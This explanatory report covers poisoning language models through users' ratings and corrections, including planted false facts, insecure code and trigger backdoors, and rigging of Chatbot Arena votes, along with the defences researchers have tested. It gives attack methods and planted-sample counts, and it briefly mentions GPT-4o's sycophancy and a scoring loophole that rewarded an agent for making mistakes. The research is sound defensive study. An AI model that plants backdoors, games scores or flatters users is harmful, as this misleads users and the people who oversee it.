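A team can delete a harmful sentence from a skill, but it can't do the same after training on ratings, because each update slightly changes the model's weights in ways that nobody can read. Still, because the model writes the answers, ratings look like a poor tool for an attacker. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested how much protection this gives. The attacker in the study has an ordinary account and can only write requests and rate the answers. These ratings go into the training data with everyone else's. Unlike the users whose ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, who meant no harm, this attacker deliberately tries to teach the model a false claim or a bad habit.

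### How a vote in one conversation affects others

Any user can get a model to state a falsehood by setting up a situation where the falsehood is a reasonable reply, such as a story. A thumbs-up for that reply can do harm outside that situation, because the model uses the same weights in every conversation and a change made for one request also affects similar ones.

Suppose a simplified model scores each answer by adding up weights for the features of the request and the answer, and a thumbs-up raises the weight of every feature present by the same amount. If a contrived request and an ordinary question about the same subject share six features out of ten, a thumbs-up for a false answer to the contrived request also raises that answer's score for the ordinary question, by six-tenths as much, even though nobody has rated it as an answer to that question.

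The attacker also needs a model that gives the false answer some of the time, but not always. If it never gives that answer, there is nothing to reward, and if it always does, training can't make the answer any more likely. Hillel and colleagues found this condition easy to arrange. The two models they trained, each with about 7 billion weights, gave the false answer in 47% and 68% of trials. GPT-5, which they used only for this check, gave it in 43%.

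### Learning from single ratings and from pairs

The main experiments used KTO, which makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely than they were before training and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term z measures how far the model's answers to that request have drifted overall. A smaller β allows more drift, and these experiments set it to 0.1. If z is 0, doubling the probability of a liked answer raises r from 0 to 0.69 and lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.483.

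The researchers also tried DPO, or direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one:

loss = −ln σ(β × (r_chosen − r_rejected))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β × r as each answer's score, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Neither formula has a term for who gave the rating or whether the answer was true.

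### Multiple-choice tests and open answers

In most experiments, the researchers mixed 200 planted ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. The planted material was a description of an invented animal called a wag, fake financial news, or code that doesn't check a web server's identity. The researchers then tested the model with ordinary questions, without the contrived setting.

| Planted material | Training | Planted ratings | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Appeared in open answers |
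|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% (5% before) | no lasting effect |
| Invented facts, larger test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | not reported | 16% |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100 added to 10,000 | 73% (34% before) | not reported |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The higher figure for the animal, 51%, comes from a version in which the attacker's requests also contained the ordinary question. The test offered only two options, so a model with no preference would pick each one half the time. The attacked model no longer favored the correct answer, that the animal doesn't exist, but it didn't clearly favor the false one either.

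The fake news result needs similar care. Small models often give false answers about markets, which is why the untrained model chose the false headline 34% of the time. Hillel and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative, since the attack had to work against a noisy starting point. But when a model has only a weak preference between two options, a smaller change in their scores is enough to reverse it. Raising the rate from 34% to 73% shifts the difference between the two options' Bradley–Terry scores by about 1.7, while raising it from 5% to 65% shifts it by about 3.6.

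People normally ask a chatbot open questions, and the planted facts rarely appeared in answers to those. With up to 5,000 rated examples, as many as 40% of them planted, the model reverted to its original answers. It took 5,000 planted ratings in a set of 10,000 to get the false content into 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that still more ratings would solve this, but another of their experiments points to a different obstacle, which is carrying the lesson over from the contrived setting to open questions. When they put ordinary questions with false answers straight into the training data, which a normal user can't do, 200 examples were enough for the model to repeat the falsehood in 93% of open answers, and the main test had used the same number.

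Insecure code was easier to plant than false claims. The model could already write the request with or without the check, so the ratings only had to shift it toward leaving the check out. This result is also more worrying in practice, because the insecure program runs normally and a programmer may never notice the missing check.

Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but the effect with DPO was much smaller. They also don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. In all these experiments, scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

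The researchers created the training records themselves to imitate an attacker's sessions. They did not test a commercial pipeline, where a company may filter ratings or combine them with other signals. At Meta, Han and colleagues applied no major filter to the hearts they trained on and kept adversarial examples, but they used the resulting reward model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. Insecure code that earned hearts could still have scored poorly on those two. Nobody has measured how much of the attack's effect would remain when reward models are combined this way.

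### Why the number of planted examples can matter more than their share

Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of planted ratings and much less on the number of clean ones. In a vote, by contrast, 100 planted ratings among 10,000 clean ones, about 1% of the data, would be irrelevant. The researchers suggest that the planted ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. Planted sessions in SkillClaw had the same advantage.

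On this explanation, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the ratings on the same subject. If none of the 10,000 honest ratings concerns wags, the attacker supplies 100% of the evidence about wags. If 300 honest users had asked about them and rejected the false answer, the attacker's share would fall to 25%. An invented animal is therefore an ideal target, and a question that thousands of people ask every day would be a much harder one. Hillel and colleagues did not test a subject on which many honest ratings contradicted the planted ones.

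The best evidence on whether the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data comes from models trained on documents rather than ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, that made the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

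Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which is closer to what happens with user feedback. They taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model.

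The share of data that is corrupted still matters when the damage is broad. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that when researchers corrupted training text at random, the model's general quality fell as the corrupted share grew, following an approximate power law. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds preferences to impose a complete target policy, meaning a chosen behaviour for every request. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), this may require adding a large set of preferences. A large user base therefore protects a model's overall quality better than its accuracy on any one fact that few people ask about.

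### Earlier attacks through annotators and code editors

*LLM Hypnosis* built on several years of work on planted preferences. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who was asked to choose the less harmful of two answers, but who added a secret word to some requests and chose the more harmful answer for those. With 0.5% of the data planted, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present and remained normal otherwise.

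Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was harder and took about 5% of the data. In the second stage of training, the reward model scores the chatbot's responses, so the annotator can no longer choose what to reward. Less data was enough if training made more passes over it or the attack targeted a single harmful topic.

DPO skips the reward model and loses some of this protection. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small model, poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs made the backdoor work every time, while poisoning 5% of a reward model's data achieved almost nothing. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which 0.5% was enough for DPO.

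These figures don't necessarily contradict the weak DPO result in *LLM Hypnosis*, because the tasks were different. A backdoor only has to work when the trigger used in training is present, while the false claim about the wag had to carry over from a contrived request to an ordinary question.

Sanderson and colleagues also found that attacks at two stages can reinforce each other. A model usually learns from example answers before it learns from preferences. When the researchers planted a backdoor only in the example answers, clean preference training seemed to remove it. But when they planted 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 of 4,500) and at most 1% of the DPO pairs, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Planted examples that failed at one stage also made an attack on the reward model succeed. A team that tests each stage separately can therefore find no problem in either and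 still release a compromised model.

Code editors give an attacker more control than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do, because users can correct the suggested code and the system may train on the correction. In *FDI* (feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) built a local code-completion system that learned from such corrections in five rounds. They planted three backdoors that made the system suggest an outdated security protocol, an advertisement or a malicious software library. With only nine planted samples in a set of 85,082, these suggestions appeared in 69%, 21% and 29% of the tests with the trigger, respectively.

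The backdoors faded as the system kept learning from clean feedback. After four clean rounds, all three had disappeared when the smallest number of samples had been planted. When planted samples had made up 1% of one round, two backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time and the third worked 31% of the time. Planting new samples in the fifth round restored the weak ones. Frequent retraining therefore helps only if the attacker stops planting samples, since an attacker can test each new version and plant more if the backdoor no longer works.

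Sun and colleagues also attacked a system that copies similar past corrections into each new request instead of retraining its model. The system accepted 88 of 94 planted corrections. When other people asked related questions, the planted instruction took effect in 0.6% to 8.8% of cases, depending on the instruction and the search method.

### Training methods designed for wrong labels

Several newer methods try to limit the effect of wrong preferences during training. Many of them assume that the errors are random. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, starts from an estimate ε of how often labels are reversed and corrects the loss accordingly:

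robust loss = ((1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the pair reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

If 10% of labels are wrong, the formula multiplies each pair's loss by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the reversed pair. Over many random mistakes, these corrections cancel the errors on average. They don't cancel 100 planted preferences that all favour the same false claim, because the formula applies the same correction to every pair and far more than 10% of the labels on that subject are wrong.

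*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) goes further with a loss called Hölder-DPO. Under ordinary DPO, a mislabelled pair keeps some influence however strongly the model disagrees with the label. Hölder-DPO reduces that influence to zero when the disagreement is most extreme. This should help against obviously wrong labels, but it may help less against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, which rewards answers the model was already giving about half the time, so the ratings don't look extreme.

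Other methods filter the data before or during training. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models check each other's choice of training data, which raised their score on a standard benchmark by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. Influence functions estimate how much each training example changed the model's behaviour. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to find biased labels in simulated experiments. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used them to remove noisy labels from a single dataset, which was small because the calculation takes a lot of computing power. Finding a harmful example this way requires trusted examples to compare it with, and a team is unlikely to have any about a claim it has never heard of.

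*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) is the most direct attempt to stop deliberate attacks. It assumes that an attacker can reverse up to K preferences in a dataset, and that the defender knows K but not which preferences were reversed. It uses a simple model like the one with shared features above, where reversing a pair always changes its push on the weights by β × v, and v is the difference between the features of the two answers. The size of v therefore shows how much damage each pair could do, whether or not anyone has reversed it. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect before training.

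Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. They measured how far each trained model ended up from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, Trim-K cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less when the attacker chose pairs to push the model towards a particular target. In that case, adding Trim-K to a penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the distance by 9.3%, from 0.1296 to 0.1176.

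Trim-K always discards K pairs, most of which may be honest. With fewer planted preferences, losing the honest pairs can outweigh the benefit. The tests also used very simple models, not full language models. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* adds new ratings instead of reversing other people's, so the current guarantee doesn't cover that attack.

Mandal et al. (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, keep a range of rewards that could fit the corrupted data instead of trusting one reward model. They train the agent to do well even under the unfavourable rewards. They prove guarantees for this method, but the work is theoretical.

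### Checking the people behind the ratings

Training methods can also account for how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to preferences on which annotators agree. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues learn a trust weight for each annotator together with the reward model, specifically to counter people who give wrong preferences on purpose. Both methods suit a paid team in which several people judge the same material, but on a public chatbot hardly anyone else rates the attacker's conversations. An attacker could also earn a high trust weight by rating honestly on every other subject before planting the false claim.

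Filters that look only at the content have done badly. Sun and colleagues tried three existing filters on their planted code, setting the planted share at 1% of samples to make it easier to find. For the outdated security protocol, one filter flagged 43.7% of the planted samples and 45.1% of the clean ones, so deleting samples at random would have worked about as well. Another flagged 2.5% of the planted samples and 2.2% of the clean ones. The third found about half of the planted material but would also have discarded 46% of the honest feedback.

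Sun and colleagues suggest judging the trustworthiness of users instead, but did not test this. They estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts to manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data, if every account contributes equally. This estimate assumes that the share of planted data matters, so an attacker would need a thousand accounts for a system with ten million users. If the number of planted examples matters more, as Souly and colleagues found, ten accounts might be enough for the larger system too.

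Limiting how many ratings each person can contribute to a training round would make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* harder for one user. With a limit of ten, 100 planted ratings would require ten accounts, and 5,000 would require 500. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested such a limit. It would barely affect honest users, since few of them rate often, but a patient attacker with Sybil accounts could get around it. A limit on each subject might work better. A team could refuse to train on a new factual claim until unrelated users had approved it in ordinary conversations, and could exclude ratings of answers that only repeat what the user supplied.

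For code, the team doesn't have to rely on the raters. An automatic security scan can find a missing identity check in a suggestion before the team uses a thumbs-up as a reward. The scan would work no matter how many people had voted for the code, but it would catch only the faults it was built to find.

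## Chatbot Arena: rigging a public vote between models

Besides changing how one model behaves, user feedback can determine which of several models people use. The best-known public vote between models takes place on a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It then had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By April, its ranking of text models drew on almost 5.8 million votes across 339 models, according to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

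A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. LMArena explains that votes cast after the reveal don't count towards the ranking.

AI companies also submit unreleased models under codenames. According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors' feedback on these models influences how companies develop, refine and release new ones. Companies also receive some of the feedback as data. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published rules under which a company could receive samples of up to 20% of the votes on its unreleased model. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows sharing conversations with companies to help them improve their models. A planted vote can therefore help the wrong version win and later end up in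 training data.

### What a hundred planted wins can do

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry score for every model to all the votes at once and reports it on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, the gap between two models depends on the odds that one beats the other:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

Suppose a new model has won 500 of 1,000 contests against opponents of equal strength. Its odds are 500 to 500, or 1, so the gap between its score and theirs is 0. If an attacker adds 100 planted wins, the model has 600 wins and 500 losses. Its odds rise to 1.2, and its score rises by about 32 points.

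That is a large gain near the top of the ranking. In early September 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, listed the leading text model at 1507 points and the model in 22nd place at 1480. Another 32 points would have put the 22nd-place model first. The top ten were within about 15 points of each other, and a model with a 15-point lead wins only about 52% of contests.

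The same 100 votes change a model's score much less when it already has many votes. The leader in September had 27,189. If it had won half of them, 100 more wins would have added only about 1.3 points, and gaining 32 points would have taken about 2,700 more wins. Every honest vote on a model dilutes the planted ones, whereas in *LLM Hypnosis*, honest ratings on other subjects did little to dilute a planted claim. New models are the most vulnerable because Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes.

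Arena publishes a margin of error with each score. It also publishes the best and worst rank the model could have given those margins, according to Arena's account of its ranking method. This discourages people from reading too much into a two-point lead. But the margins cover only chance variation, and planted votes narrow them, as any extra votes do.

### Recognising an unnamed model

Anonymity is supposed to prevent this attack, since people can't vote for a favourite they don't recognise. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, January 2025) tested how well it works. Models often give their names when asked, but Arena discards votes when an answer contains a model's name, so the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise a model by the words it used. With well-chosen requests, the classifiers could tell the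 target from other models with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. Answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A company can recognise its own model even more easily, because it can log everything the model writes and look for a match. It also has an obvious motive to do so. Outsiders may have a motive too. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* that a high rank could persuade many people to download a model with a hidden backdoor.

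Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking with about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker recognised the target 95% of the time, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and didn't vote otherwise.

| Change in rank | Planted votes | Requests sent to the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
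| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker sent far more requests than votes because the site chooses which models compete, and the target appeared in only about one contest in 65. Votes against a model also worked. Moving the leader down to second place took 557 votes, and moving the third-placed model down one place took 3,125, partly because that model already had 77,509 votes.

### How votes in other contests help

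An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes nearly every contest. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that votes in the other contests are useful too. The simplest reason is that a rival's score falls when it loses to any model, which may let the target overtake it.

Votes on contests between other models can also raise the target's score, because the scores depend on each other. Suppose model T has met only model X, and each has won half of their contests. X has also won 50 of its 100 contests with model Y, so all three have the same score. If an attacker adds 20 wins for X over Y, X's record against Y becomes 70 to 50, which puts X about 58 points ahead. T is still level with X, so T is also about 58 points ahead of Y. On the real site, each model has met many others, so one vote has a much smaller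 effect, but it spreads in the same way.

Min and colleagues simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They mostly tried to promote six models that started, on average, in 92nd place. With 5,000 rigged contests, voting only when the target appeared raised it by one place at best, while voting in every contest raised it by five. With 50,000, the gains were 13 and 22 places. In another test, the target rose by five or six places without appearing in any new contest.

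According to the paper's summary, an attacker needs only hundreds of votes to raise a model's ranking. That fits a gain of one place, given that 5,000 votes gained five, but the detailed results don't include a test that small. The vote counts in the two studies measure different things. Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker enters, so their figures are comparable to the requests in the table above, not the planted votes.

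These results assume that the attacker can identify every model. When half of the contests involved models the attacker couldn't identify, the target still rose by four to six places. Well-known models were harder to move. Across the 22 models in Huang and colleagues' study, voting in every contest raised a model by about two places on average, and GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place.

Honest votes arriving at the same time gave little protection. With 100,000 of them added, the target lost at most two of the ten places it had gained from 20,000 rigged contests. Both studies ran simulations on old votes, so neither shows how many planted votes would have got past the live site's defences.

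### Making an attack more expensive

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the model

On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The attacker pays only for the sample answers needed to train the classifiers, which cost at most $440 in the experiment.

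Requiring people to log in with a phone number or an existing online account raises the price of each account, and a rate limit raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. Suppose an account costs $1 and an attack needs 45,000 requests. With a limit of 100 requests per account, the attacker needs 450 accounts and pays $450. A limit of ten raises that to 4,500 accounts and $4,500. Honest visitors would barely notice a limit of 100, but a limit of ten would stop some of the site's most active voters. People may also ask different questions once they have to log in and are no longer anonymous, and the votes would then reflect a different mix of tasks.

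A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, slightly raises the attacker's cost for every action. Refusing to count votes on repeated requests could add far more. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to spend about $2.20 to train classifiers for each new request, or $99,000 for 45,000 requests. But Min and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on requests that weren't in its training data. An attacker with a classifier like that wouldn't need to pay again for each request, so the estimate may be much too high.

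### Looking for unusual voters

The site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Suppose honest visitors prefer a certain model in half of its contests. The chance that an honest visitor votes for it seven times out of seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Huang and colleagues used a test that flags anything less likely than 1%, which would catch an attacker who voted for the model all seven times. Six out of six has a probability of 1.6% and would pass, so an attacker who stopped at six votes per account could cast 696 votes with 116 accounts. Lowering the threshold would let each account cast more votes undetected, but raising it would flag more honest voters, and even at 1% the test would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million.

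Huang and colleagues ran a test that looks at votes for all models. It caught attackers who voted at random in contests without the target model, but not those who followed the public ranking in those contests. The researchers then tried publishing a ranking with small random errors. Attackers who followed it would copy the errors, which made their votes easier to detect. Larger errors improved detection but made the published ranking less accurate.

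Min and colleagues tested three defences on their own attacks:

- Suspending accounts that abstained many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from waiting for the target. An attacker can avoid this by voting at random in the other contests.
- The test for unusual voters caught one of the two methods that use every contest. When the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, detection fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The other method was hard to detect even without this change.
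- Discarding votes that went against a strong favourite still left the target six or seven places higher, even with the strictest setting, which treated any model with more than a 70% chance of winning as a strong favourite.

Discarding surprising votes would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If one model wins 75% of the honest votes against another, the filter would delete the other 25%, and the weaker model would appear never to win.

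Both teams told the site's operators about the problem in the late summer of 2024, and members of the Arena team became co-authors of the study by Huang and colleagues. The site already had bot detection, rate limits and a system for finding malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its operators said they knew of no attempt to rig the ranking, but this is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. Huang and colleagues accept that no defence would stop someone with enough money to hire real people to vote.

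### Choosing the best of many private tests

A company can also gain an advantage even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleged that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. The AI company Cohere, which presented the findings as its own, reported that Meta had tested as many as 27 versions in one month.

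Publishing only the highest result tends to inflate the score through luck, as with SkillClaw's best-so-far scores. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes. A score based on that many votes is typically off by about 6 points in either direction, so the highest of the 50 will be about 14 points too high on average.

Arena rejected several of the paper's claims. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. The paper had suggested that private testing could add more than 100 points, but Arena said this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of random variation. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. If the original 3,000 votes stay in the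 total, 3,000 new ones would halve the gain, and 27,000 would cut it to about one point.

Eleven points is far less than 100, but in September 2026 it would have lifted the model in 12th place into the top ten until the new votes came in. In a similar dispute over repeated tests of the same model, one model scored 1069 in one test and 1054 in another. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain the difference. Even if it does, a company that is free to publish either score will choose the higher one.

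Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is good for users. This is true if the version that wins on Arena is also the best for other work. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' response that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operators added the publicly available version to the site and released more than 2,000 contests for people to inspect. New votes would not have corrected this problem, because voters did like the customised version.

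The paper also alleged that some companies received much more of the site's data than others and could use it to tune their models to Arena. An experiment with such data produced a gain of 112%. Arena pointed out that the test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a company would gain with human voters.

The rules have since become stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing remains preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after the paper reported that many had disappeared without notice. But companies may still test several versions and keep the results of the rejected ones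 private.

Both sides had a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere competes in the ranking, and Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. By June 2026, these sales were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Correcting for length and style

Honest voters may also prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Arena's correction, called style control, adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, the formula would be:

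ln(odds that A wins) = rA − rB + c × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The fit estimates c, the effect of length, together with the models' scores. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times. In 900 contests, A's answer is longer, always by the same amount, and A wins 60% of them. In the other 100, the answers are equally long, and A wins half. A wins 590 times in all, which would normally put it about 63 points ahead. With the length term, the two models get the same score, because A has no advantage when the lengths are equal.

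The correction can go too far. If A's longer answers won because they included a step that B left out, A deserved some of the credit that the formula gives to length. The correction also covers only the features that Arena measures, so it can miss flattery, which may not make an answer any longer.

Arena has used the same method for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model they had been chatting with. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says it added a term for each bias when it began counting these votes in May.

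None of this stops a deliberate attack. When Min and colleagues rigged the version of the ranking that corrects for length, the models they promoted still rose four places on average. Vicuna-7B rose as many as 13 places, compared with nine in the ordinary ranking.

Arena added a separate ranking for agents in June 2026 that uses behavioural signals, such as whether people download the agent's files, express disapproval or repeat a request. These signals need careful design too. One measure, steerability, originally counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent could therefore score only by first making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge.

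## BlenderBot 3: telling careful raters from careless and hostile ones

Arena looks for suspicious voters so that it can discard their votes. A team that trains a model on strangers' ratings has a harder problem, because it must decide how far to trust each person. Meta faced this problem in August 2022, when it put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites as a warning Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. Meta therefore collected the conversations and planned to train on them later in large batches, rather than have the chatbot learn live. This left time to filter them.

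Visitors could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Anyone could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

### What strangers contributed

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that Meta gathered more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the part they analysed, 31% of users gave at least one rating, and about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages received one. That is several times the rate for Google's coding assistant, perhaps because a banner told visitors that the chatbot was a flawed prototype and that their feedback could improve it.

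Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. By this definition, 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) were adversarial. The share also depends on who visits. A small advertising trial before the launch drew far fewer hostile visitors, whereas after the press coverage many people came to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

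To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues asked three paid crowdworkers to judge each of several thousand messages and took the majority view.

| User's reaction to the message | Crowdworkers called it good, ordinary conversations | Crowdworkers called it good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
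| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

Thumbs-up ratings added little information, since crowdworkers liked most of the unrated messages too. Thumbs-down ratings were more informative, although crowdworkers disagreed with about half of them. Some of those ratings may still have been right, because the users knew what they wanted from the chatbot and the crowdworkers had to guess.

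People who abused the chatbot often rated it fairly. When they marked a message as off topic or nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with them slightly more often than with polite users. The chatbot's messages were worse in abusive conversations, which made agreement about faults more likely. Even so, rudeness alone was a poor reason to discard someone's ratings.

### Judging messages and judging people

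In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which they knew which labels were wrong. Simulated users labelled 200 short texts as safe or unsafe, about ten texts each. Half of the users were honest. The other half, the trolls, gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled texts.

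The main filters all start by dividing the labels into several parts. A model trains on all but one part and predicts the labels in the part it has not seen. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious. The filters differ in what they do next:

- Judging single labels means removing every suspicious one.
- Judging users means removing everything from anyone with too many suspicious labels.
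- Doing both means removing the worst users and then the suspicious labels of everyone else.
- A blended score averages the model's trust in a label with its trust in the same user's other labels. If the model gives a label a 60% chance of being right but the user's other labels average 20%, an equal blend gives 40%, and the filter may drop a label that looked acceptable by itself.

The table gives the classifier's error rate when half of the users were of the kind named at the top of each column. Careless users assigned labels at random most of the time.

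| Filter | Honest users only | Trolls who reverse labels | Careless users | Trolls who call subtle abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Single labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Judging users as well as individual labels helped most against trolls who reversed labels, because a troll who gives one false label usually gives more. Discarding all of a user's labels was too indiscriminate by itself, since the trolls also gave some correct ones. Judging users brought no further gain against careless users.

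All four filters increased the error rate when trolls submitted only subtle abuse and always called it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of correctly labelled examples of such texts, which left nothing to check the trolls' labels against. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* had the same advantage, because no honest user had rated text about the invented animal. This explanation may be incomplete, since the filter that judged whole users removed 63% of the wrong labels and no correct ones, and the error rate still rose to 38%.

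Ju and colleagues also tried the blended score on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users. It identified poor messages better than judging each message alone, but the test did not examine users' ratings.

Removing unreliable users helped only slightly with real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its predictions matched crowdworkers' judgements on 80.7% of test messages. Removing users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources reached 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers' labels because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers.

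Meta then retrained the chatbot using a reward model trained on users' ratings, crowdworkers' labels and safety data. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of this gain came from filtering out bad raters.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When several people judge the same item, a team can compare their judgments. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how to do this for patient records, where the true answer may never be available.

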